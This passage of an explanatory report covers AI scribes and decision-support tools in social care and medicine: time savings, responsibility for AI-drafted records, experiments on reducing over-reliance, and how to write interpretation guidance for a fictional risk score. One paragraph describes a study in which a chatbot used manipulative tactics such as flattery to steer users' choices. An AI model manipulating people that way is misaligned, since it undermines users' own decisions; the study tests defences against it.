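Checking is easier to justify for long documents than for short ones. In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool cut the average time to write up an adult social care assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Even if those 1.5 hours included no checking, a worker could spend another hour checking the assessment and still save 1.5 hours. For a case note that takes 20 minutes to write without AI, a 20-minute check would cancel out any time saved.

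Replies to patients are even shorter, and it is doubtful that AI drafts save time on them. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. A newer study of a patient portal, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), found that errors and extra details in drafts can give physicians more editing to do.

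In the Swindon figures, the average assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. This is a gain if workers no longer had to stop and type, but if they asked fewer questions, the record may lack facts that checking the draft cannot recover.

Reported time savings in social work vary widely. Dumfries and Galloway's pilot team saved up to nine hours a week per worker on average, but only about 300 of the 1,100 staff the council has trained use the tool regularly. Some of the institute's interviewees had halved their time on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes research, commissioned by the maker of one tool, in which practitioners said they saved time but sometimes had to make lengthy edits.

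Parker argues that employers should protect some of the time the tools save for checking. That seems right, but it conflicts with a common reason for buying them. One manager in the institute's study wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. Workers who have to make two visits will probably skim more of their drafts.

Checked AI notes should be judged against the notes people write themselves, which also contain errors. Omissions are particularly common in intensive care documentation, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. Parker suggests that AI drafts may be as good as a stretched social worker's notes. This is plausible for completeness, but a tired worker who leaves things out is unlikely to invent suicidal thoughts, so the average number of errors wouldn't show which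 kind of record is safer. A fair test would compare finished records of both kinds with recordings of the same conversations.

### Who is responsible for the record?

In practice, councils and suppliers expect social workers to check and correct the AI's draft, and Bruff said that social workers accept this as part of their professional ethics. The institute warned that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions for errors the tool introduced. The Department of Health and Social Care says that a member of staff at a care provider must review any care plan written with AI for accuracy.

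The public also seems to want a person to check what AI writes, and probably with more than a two-minute skim. In the CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers described an experiment in which English carers read about a social care assessment. When the scenario included an AI summary but didn't mention a social worker checking it, their ratings fell on nearly every measure, including fairness.

It is reasonable to hold a social worker responsible for what she can check, such as whether a client denied thoughts of suicide, but she can't check everything. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a worker would find harder to spot than a false statement. An employer could look for it by comparing many notes. In Dumfries and Galloway, workers must edit every note, and their line managers provide further quality assurance.

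The institute wants regulators and councils to produce guidance on using these tools in statutory work, with "clear accountability structures", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. When the government published its November 2026 guidance, Isabelle Trowler, England's chief social worker for children, said organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. For AI scribes, that should include keeping recordings long enough for staff to check them and giving staff time to do so during the working day.

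## Do warnings, explanations and workflow changes work better than training?

Training happens before people use the tool, but developers and employers can also change what people see and do while making a decision. They can add a warning, show the AI's reasoning, require people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, or hide outputs that are probably wrong. Each of these measures has helped in at least one experiment, but often by less than the headline result suggests. None of the studies described here compared such a measure with a training course.

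### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that AI could still mislead trained doctors. They then tested a nudge, which changes how information appears but leaves people free to decide. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group of doctors also saw two cues whenever they opened a recommendation.

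The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, shown at the top of the panel. Qazi and colleagues call this an anchor, because it sets the doctor's expectations before she reads the advice. The second was a coloured signal for the particular case. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

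- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90, 75 and 60 average 75, which is below 80, so the doctor sees the color red. Ratings of 95, 90 and 85 give orange, and even one rating of 99 rules out green.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines three cases with flawed advice and three with sound advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was flawed. Much of the gain probably came from the final diagnosis, because it again carried far more marks than any other item, according to Syfrah (2026),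 a website that reproduces the trial's registration.

The coloured signal gave doctors new information, so their improvement doesn't establish that the nudge made them more vigilant. The signal was in effect a second opinion on each recommendation, partly from two models made by other companies. A doctor could do better just by distrusting whatever was marked red, without examining the case any more closely. She would then be deferring to the signal, which works only as long as the signal is right. Both cues appeared together, so the trial can't show how much the accuracy figure would have achieved alone.

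The signal may also work less well on an LLM's natural mistakes. The errors in the trial were deliberate, so the models rating the advice had a fair chance of detecting a conflict with their own answers. When ChatGPT makes a mistake unprompted, the wrong answer is presumably one it rates as plausible, and the other models may rate it as plausible too. The signal could then be orange or even green for advice that should be marked red.

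### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A written warning is much easier to add than three extra models. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A fictional AI labelled the first 60 samples. It mislabelled ten of them, always those with one particular 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

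In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, the warned participants read only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong, while the AI was on.

| Experiment | Warned about errors | Told the AI was 80% correct | Told neither | Worked without AI |
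|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | 13% | 20% | 29% | – |
| Second (198 online participants) | About 17% | – | About 30% | – |
| Third (243 online participants) | 32% | – | 35% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's risk of error than its accuracy. The results of the first experiment fit this conclusion, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. Only the group told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. But "wrong in one case out of five" is as easy to write as "80% accurate", so even a small and uncertain benefit is enough reason to prefer the error wording.

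The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People with the AI and a warning made eight times as many errors on these samples as people without the AI.

After the AI was switched off, the error rate was 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning, and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning helped people avoid picking up the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But this is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

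Warnings may achieve little because people often already know that the AI is fallible. At the end of the first experiment, the students who had been told nothing estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The true figure was 17%, and both other groups overestimated it by more. Yet the students who had been told nothing had followed more of the wrong recommendations than either of those groups. To avoid these errors, they needed to look at the sample and trust what they saw.

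The warnings in the first experiment didn't seem to make people reject good advice, which is the usual danger. Error rates on the samples that the AI labelled correctly were similar in all three groups. But most of those samples were so easy that hardly anyone got them wrong. A social worker reading an ambiguous referral can't check the AI's answer by counting dark cells, so a warning might well lead her to reject a correct score.

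A warning may work better if it appears at the same time as the bad advice. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. Without any protection, people made the choice the chatbot promoted 71.7% of the time. When a second program warned them during the conversation, this fell to 53.7%. Briefing people about such tactics beforehand didn't reduce the rate by a statistically significant amount. Each group had only 30 people, though, and manipulation by a chatbot is a different problem from an error by a diagnostic tool.

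### Showing the AI's reasoning

Early tests of whether explanations help people notice an AI's bad reasoning were discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased AI and, for some of them, highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its answer. The highlighting did not undo the harm from the biased advice. Image explanations may add little even when the AI is good. In a study described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with highlighting as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

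Written explanations from an LLM looked more promising. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
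|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct even though the diagnosis was wrong.)

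Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

Most of their 7.2-point advantage over that group must therefore have come from elsewhere. One likely source is GPT-4, which got one more case in 20 right when asked to reason step by step, and this could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, although this also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most.

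The contrast with the 2023 study is smaller than it first appears. That study tested whether explanations protect people from a biased AI, whereas most of GPT-4's advice was right, and much of its benefit came from people following it. Neither study offers much evidence that explanations help people reject wrong answers.

Written explanations may still help more than highlighting. A highlighted area of a lung shows where the AI found its evidence, but it looks much the same whether or not the AI interpreted that evidence correctly. Step-by-step reasoning contains claims that a reader can check, such as that a scan shows several masses in the liver. Radiologists are unusually well placed to check such claims because they have the scan and know how to read it. To check a written explanation, a social worker would need the same access to the records behind it.

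Radiologists who saw the list followed its first entry in most of the cases where that entry was wrong, even though doctors often consider several possible diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. An AI that lists "possible concerns" about a family could have the same effect.

### Making people think before they see the advice

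Cognitive forcing interrupts someone's quick judgement during a decision so that they have to think it through. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

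Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
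|---|---|---|---|
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex people found the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people in the forcing groups still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. They were no more accurate overall than people who saw the suggestion immediately. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that the forcing groups were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing seems to have made people reject more bad advice but also some good advice.

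The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait. The wait would add little to the 12 minutes a child protection team spends on a report, but it would add half an hour to the shift of a nurse who gets 60 alerts.

Acceptance is another problem, because people tended to handle wrong AI advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more when the task included choosing the best replacement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Staff who find a step irritating will probably look for a way around it, such as entering any answer just to see the AI's.

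Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which it failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies, a task much closer to social work than choosing ingredients. In the chatbot experiment, the warning that worked alone had no detectable benefit when people also had to write a reply to it. Writing the reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but the researchers didn't test this.

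Deciding first can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions made doctors more accurate if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Douglas County's screening teams also mostly defended the decision they had reached before opening the score. If a tool is usually right, people who defend their first answer could make more mistakes than they avoid.

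A sensible compromise is to examine the evidence the tool lacks, then look at its output, and then decide, as the teams in the Colorado trial did. Nobody has tested this order on its own, but it at least gives people something to weigh the score against without committing them to an answer.

### Hiding outputs that are probably wrong

Developers can also use selective prediction, which hides a tool's least reliable outputs so that nobody can follow them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that when the tool withholds a prediction, people may decide differently than they would have without the tool.

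Researchers gave 259 American clinicians the records of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. An AI estimated the likelihood of each condition separately. The clinicians chose treatments for three patients without the AI and then for six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

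The results below cover only the conditions for which the tool would have withheld its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they had no AI. Accuracy recovered only partly, and even that is uncertain because Jabbour and colleagues compared the AI groups only with the cases treated without AI, not with each other.

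Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe" the condition was present. If this is the reason, a single reminder wasn't enough. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a prediction that heart failure is likely, and no prediction for pneumonia, may settle on heart failure.

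In child protection, a missed case could be a child nobody visits. An agency whose tool leaves some scores blank would need to check whether workers start treating a blank as reassuring.

The experiment also tested the method under easier conditions than real practice. The researchers knew each patient's diagnosis, so they could make the tool withhold every wrong prediction, and about 89% of the predictions it withheld were wrong. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are unreliable, so it will show some wrong ones and withhold more of the right ones.

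### Effects, costs and side effects

The experiments used different tasks and measured different things, so their results can't be ranked by size.

| Measure | Effect when the AI was wrong | Cost | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and coloured signal | Not separated from the overall gain of 7.6 points | Three models have to assess each recommendation | People may defer to the signal |
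| Written warning | 13 to 16 points fewer errors in two experiments, 3 in another | Almost none | No sign of lost good advice, but on an easy task |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Little or no change compared with a bare diagnosis | About 190 words to read instead of 60 | None clear, though a list of diagnoses did badly |
| Cognitive forcing | Wrong suggestions followed 48% of the time instead of 64% | Time and irritation | Some good advice probably lost |
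| Withholding predictions | 55% correct instead of 50% | The tool must detect its own errors | More missed cases than without AI |

A warning about the error rate is the easiest measure for an agency to justify because it costs so little, but it probably won't help much. The coloured signal has the best evidence from working doctors, but most agencies would have to persuade their supplier to build it. Agencies can decide when staff open the AI output without involving the supplier.

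It is unclear whether warnings, explanations or workflow changes work better than training. All the doctors in the nudge trial had completed at least ten hours of training on LLMs, so the trial measured what the cues added to training (7.6 points) rather than comparing the two. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis without AI in which cognitive forcing improved accuracy more than educational strategies did. In the chatbot experiment, a warning on the spot also did better than a briefing beforehand, but a briefing is much less training than a course with practice and feedback.

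Some of these measures may depend on training. In an exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians who had used decision support tools before regained all of their lost accuracy when the AI withheld its wrong predictions. Clinicians without that experience regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. The experienced users were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so their experience may not explain the difference. Jabbour and colleagues still suggest that formal training could reduce missed cases by teaching clinicians to keep considering a condition when the AI gives no prediction for it.

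## How should guidance on interpreting an AI tool be written?

Interpretation guidance is the document that tells users of one tool what its output means and what to do with it. Its readers have a particular score, flag or draft on the screen and a decision to make. If a tool withholds its prediction about pneumonia, for example, the guidance should tell the clinician that a missing prediction doesn't mean the patient is free of it.

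Employers usually have other documents about the same tool, written for different readers. A technical manual helps IT staff install and maintain the software. A policy sets out who may use it and for what purposes. A consent notice informs clients that the service uses AI and what happens to their data. A social worker could read all three without learning whether a score of 16 out of 20 is alarming.

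### Labels and model cards

Guidance writers can borrow much from existing labels. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinical staff, using a sepsis model as the example. The label lists the model's name and version, what it predicts, how well it performed and where, directions for use, and warnings, including when to stop using the model. The directions and warnings are the most useful parts to copy because technical documents often lack them.

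Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 as short reports on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The Coalition for Health AI now offers a model card template for health tools. Model cards are mainly for people who choose or inspect a model, so they're a good source of facts for interpretation guidance but shouldn't replace it.

US rules have also required some software developers to disclose such facts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and funded the tool, its intended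 use, its known risks, its training data and its performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the descriptions had to be in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the descriptions to a nutrition label.

This requirement still applies in early December 2026, but it will end within weeks. In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed abolishing the requirement to provide them. It finalised that change in October 2026, although it removed only 14 certification criteria overall instead of the proposed 34. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and Nonalgorithmic gives the effective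 date as 28 December. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that developers will also no longer need to manage and monitor the risks of their predictive tools to keep their certification.

Hospitals can still get this information by asking for it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring it at purchase and again with every model update. Child protection agencies should do the same, since the federal rule covered only certified health record software, not a county's referral score.

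### Explaining the output and its limits

Even with a complete set of source attributes, the local service still has to explain what a flag means among its own clients. The table contrasts weak and better wording for the hypothetical suicide-risk flag described earlier, as used in the general clinic. The other details are fictional.

| Item | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Decision it supports | Supports clinical decision-making in suicide prevention. | Use the flag to decide whom to phone this week for a fuller assessment. |
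| What it predicts | Identifies high-risk patients. | It predicts a suicide attempt that leads to hospital treatment within 12 months. |
| What each level means | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%. | Of every 100 patients with a flag, about 7 will make an attempt and 93 won't. About 1 in 450 patients without a flag will too. |
| What it did not see | Uses a wide range of patient data. | It doesn't use anything the patient says today, or notes from other clinics. |
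| Where and on whom it was tested | Extensively validated. | We last tested this version in March 2026, on adults at this clinic. |
| Known failures | As with any AI, errors may occur. | It misses 2 in every 10 patients who make an attempt. |
| When not to use it | Use with caution in some populations. | Don't use it for anyone under 18, or to decide on admission or discharge. |

The first two items need to be close together, because people can know what a tool predicts without knowing how that bears on their decision. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. In a simulated session, three teams were shown the score while they decided on past referrals. One team said it didn't know "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it". The score predicted removal from home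 within two years, while the team was deciding whether to investigate. Guidance can explain the difference by saying, "The score predicts removal from home within the next two years, and you are deciding whether someone should visit now."

The third item is best written in natural frequencies, such as "7 of every 100 people". The Sibyl study seems at first to count against including them. Zytek and colleagues built several displays for the score, and 13 screeners tried three of the main ones and a general ranking of factors on cases with simulated data.

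| Display | Share of 73 case analyses in which screeners called it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors that raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% |
| Past cases with the same score, including the percentage removed from home | 20.5% |
| A "sandbox" for changing facts and seeing the new score | 16.4% |
| General importance of each factor to the model | 0% |

But the second display also showed how hundreds of factors were distributed among past cases. Screeners thought this was too much to take in during a decision, though possibly useful in training. A simpler explanation for its low rating is that the percentage is the same for every child with a given score, so someone who has learned it gains nothing from seeing it again, whereas the reasons for a score change from child to child. This suggests that guidance and training should teach the percentages, and that the screen should show a short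 reminder of them and the reasons for the score.

Some workers will object to the frequencies themselves. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten possible changes to the Allegheny tool with 12 call screeners and supervisors. The workers liked ideas that gave them more understanding, more control and a way to give feedback, but were uneasy about comparing families with similar past cases and about statistical measures of uncertainty. The Colorado screeners also objected to a display of similar cases, because their profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another.

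A natural frequency summarises past cases, so a worker may reasonably object that the child she is assessing isn't one of them. The guidance should state that the figure describes a group, and that what she knows about this child may put his risk well above or below it.

If the tool lists the reasons for a score, the guidance also has to explain how to read the list. Data scientists call anything that raises a score a "positive contribution", which could sound like good news to a social worker. Zytek and colleagues used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", and cut the default list from more than 400 factors to 10. Even these terms can mislead screeners, who also wanted to know what could change to reduce a child's risk. The model can't show that because it only finds patterns. "Past referrals raise this score, but they may not be what puts the child at risk"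 would be better than "Past referrals: positive contribution".

Knowing what information a tool leaves out helps people use their own knowledge. Participants in the Sibyl study trusted the model less when it left out important facts they knew about. That is sensible if the facts matter, but a worker who knows in advance what the score omits can consider the missing facts without dismissing what the score does include.

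Guidance should describe specific failures, partly because the Berlin students learned to watch only for the kinds of failure they had met. It should also give error rates rather than accuracy rates, for the reason found in the experiment on warnings. A service that doesn't know its tool's error rate should say so in the guidance, since "we have not tested this here" is also useful information.

### What to do when the tool and the practitioner disagree

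The remaining items concern action, and standard phrases about professional judgement are particularly unhelpful here.

| Item | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Clinicians should exercise professional judgement at all times. | Check that the record belongs to this patient. Ask what you know that the record doesn't contain. Then decide on all the evidence. |
| Recording it | Document the rationale for any override. | Write one line whether you agree or disagree: the flag, your decision and your main reason. |
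| Reporting errors | Raise issues through the appropriate channels. | If the data behind a flag are wrong, phone the records desk today. Someone will reply within two working days. |

In the Colorado sessions, screeners who disagreed with the score had no clear way to resolve the disagreement. Sometimes they ignored the score, and sometimes they tried to justify it by guessing how the model worked. They needed guidance on what to check, and an instruction to use their judgement would not have helped because they were already doing so.

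Guidance for new staff should also tell them to ask a colleague when they don't understand a case, and not to rely on the score alone. Zytek and colleagues also tested Sibyl with 12 data and social scientists who had no screening experience. They reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of them couldn't follow a case description and so deferred to the model completely.

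People also seem to care more about human review than about most technical details. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel of health professionals, other staff, patients, carers and students. Of the 20 transparency features the workshops produced, participants most often considered human review of automated decisions critical (84%). A briefing of up to 20 minutes on how researchers explain AI models barely changed what the panel required. The panel was a small group of volunteers, so the 84% doesn't represent hospital staff in general. But the result is some reason for guidance to give more space to disagreement with the tool than to how the algorithm works.

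The panel wanted more transparency for riskier uses and the least for tools that only provide information. The length of guidance can vary in the same way. A page is reasonable for a referral score, while a few lines may be enough for a tool that only finds policy documents. Guidance for an AI scribe falls in between and could consist mostly of the checking routine described earlier.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) offers a model for recording a disagreement. Certified software must let users give feedback on alerts that are based on clinical evidence rather than predictions. The feedback record includes the alert, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. Software can fill in most of these automatically, so the practitioner only has to write the reason.

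It's best to ask the worker for her reason whether or not she agrees with the tool. If only disagreement needs an explanation, agreeing is quicker, and some Allegheny workers complied with scores just to avoid the paperwork. Recording both agreements and disagreements also lets the service compare how often each turned out well.

### A complete page for a fictional score

The fictional county of Eastmere gives its child protection workers a score from 1 to 5 for each new referral. Its guidance fits on one page:

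| Eastmere Referral Score, version 2.1 | Guidance for screening staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use it for | Helping you decide whether to investigate a new referral. Read the referral, look at the score, then decide. |
| What it predicts | Whether the child will enter foster care within 12 months. It doesn't measure harm or predict whether a visit would help. |
| What each score means | Of every 1,000 children with a score of 1, 5 entered care. The number was 20 for a score of 2, 50 for a 3, 120 for a 4 and 300 for a 5. So 700 of every 1,000 children with the highest score did not enter care. These figures describe groups, and this child's risk may be higher or lower. A blank means the tool couldn't produce a score. It doesn't mean low risk. |
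| What it doesn't see | The new referral, records from outside Eastmere, and anything added to the file since midnight. |
| Where we tested it | On 10,000 children referred to Eastmere in 2024. Only 60 were unaccompanied migrant children, too few to know how well it works for them. |
| Known failures | About 3 in 4 of the children who entered care had scored below 5. A score of 1 is less reassuring if the family has no Eastmere records: 8 in 1,000 of these children entered care, compared with 2 in 1,000 of the others. Duplicate files can make a score too low. |
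| Don't use it | When the law requires an investigation, for unborn children, as evidence in court, or to close an open case. |
| If you disagree | Check that the file is for the right family. Ask what you know that the score leaves out, and whether it makes the child more or less safe. If you're unsure, ask a colleague who hasn't seen the score. You don't need permission to disagree. |
| What to record | One line, whether or not you agree. For example: "Score 5, no visit. Teacher saw the fall that caused the bruise. Earlier reports were about an ex-partner who has moved away." We use these notes to check the tool, not to rate staff. |
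| If something looks wrong | Phone Priya Nair on extension 4410 the same day. She'll reply within two working days and warn other teams if their scores may be wrong too. |

The figures come from the county's test, in which each child counted once:

| Score | Children | Entered care within 12 months | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 90 | 50 |
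| 4 | 900 | 108 | 120 |
| 5 | 300 | 90 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 368 | 37 |

Using the same denominator for every score makes it easy to see that children with a score of 5 were 60 times as likely to enter care as those with a score of 1. Rates of "1 in 200" for the lowest score and "3 in 10" for the highest would be just as correct but harder to compare.

Children with the highest score are at greatest risk, but they made up only 90 of the 368 who entered care. The other 278 (76%) had lower scores, because so many more children have them. Without that line under "Known failures", a team could easily treat any score below 5 as safe.

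The warning about families without records is based on the 4,000 children who scored 1. Of the 2,000 with no Eastmere records, 16 entered care, compared with 4 of the 2,000 with records. These counts are too small to justify a figure as precise as "four times the risk", but the difference is large enough to mention. Both risks are low, and the warning is meant only to explain that a score of 1 can reflect a lack of records.

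The page leaves out the confidence interval for a score of 5, which runs from about 25% to 35%. The interval would matter to someone evaluating the tool and belongs in the technical manual, but a screener would probably do the same thing at 25% as at 35%.

### Testing the draft on its readers

Anyone who writes a page like this already knows what the score means, so they can't easily judge whether the page is clear. Even informed guesses about what users want are often wrong. The Geneva team proposed 151 ways to make AI more transparent, and its panel accepted only 79 without changes.

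Asking users whether they find the guidance helpful isn't enough either. In the Sibyl study, the most common reason screeners came to trust the model more was that it agreed with them, which has little to do with understanding it. A better test is to give users sample outputs, ask them what the outputs mean, and count the misreadings.

Eastmere could ask 12 screeners who haven't seen the page to read it and then answer questions like these in their own words, with the page still in front of them:

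| Question | Right answer | Misreading it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Of 10 children with a score of 5, about how many would you expect to enter care within a year? | 3 | The top score means removal is likely |
| The caller describes a fresh burn and the score is 1. Has the tool taken the burn into account? | No | The score is a judgement on the referral |
| The score is blank. What does that tell you about the child's risk? | Nothing | A blank means low risk |
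| The score is 5 and you decide not to investigate. Whose permission does the tool require? | Nobody's | A high score is an instruction |

Open questions work better than multiple choice here, because a list of options can give away the answer or hide a misreading the author hadn't thought of. It also helps to ask a few screeners the same questions when they have only the score screen. If they do as well as those who also had the page, the page isn't adding much.

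Suppose an earlier draft put the sentence about blanks under "Don't use it", and 5 of the 12 screeners took a blank to mean low risk. The sentence was correct, but someone wondering what a blank means would look under "What each score means". The author moves it there and tests the page again with 12 new people, since the first group has learned the answer.

Twelve people are enough to find common misreadings. If one in five screeners would misread an item, the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is 93% (1 − 0.8¹²). For a misreading that affects one in twenty, the chance is 46%. Even if all 12 get an item right, the true rate of misreading could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. An agency with hundreds of staff should therefore keep collecting misreadings after launch, perhaps by asking each team one of the questions every few months.

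Answering a comprehension question correctly also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the selective prediction experiment, clinicians who had confirmed what a missing prediction meant still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Comprehension tests can therefore help find unclear guidance, but they can't show whether people will act on guidance they understand.

### Will anyone read it?

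ONC's main argument for abolishing source attributes was that clinicians didn't use them. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2025), ONC wrote that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that patients had benefited. Software developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had earlier estimated that more transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone.

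This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, the developers had to bear its costs, and a lack of public evidence could just mean that nobody had published the usage figures. Nonalgorithmic also reports a point from the public comments that the real readers were the hospital teams who buy AI tools and check their safety. This is a good defence of labels but not of interpretation guidance, which fails if frontline staff don't read it.

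The objection is serious for social work too, since some Douglas County workers admitted they hadn't read their materials. A page the length of Eastmere's takes about two minutes to read, and Douglas teams had less than three minutes to discuss each report, so staff won't read a page while making a decision like that. They need to read it beforehand, ideally in training, and the screen should show the one or two sentences they are most likely to need. Eastmere could put this beside every score of 5: "About 3 in 10 children with this score enter care within a year. The score doesn't include today's referral."

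Employers can also count how many staff open the guidance for their own tool. If hardly anyone does, employers should move more of it onto the tool's screen.

### Does guidance shift the blame to staff?

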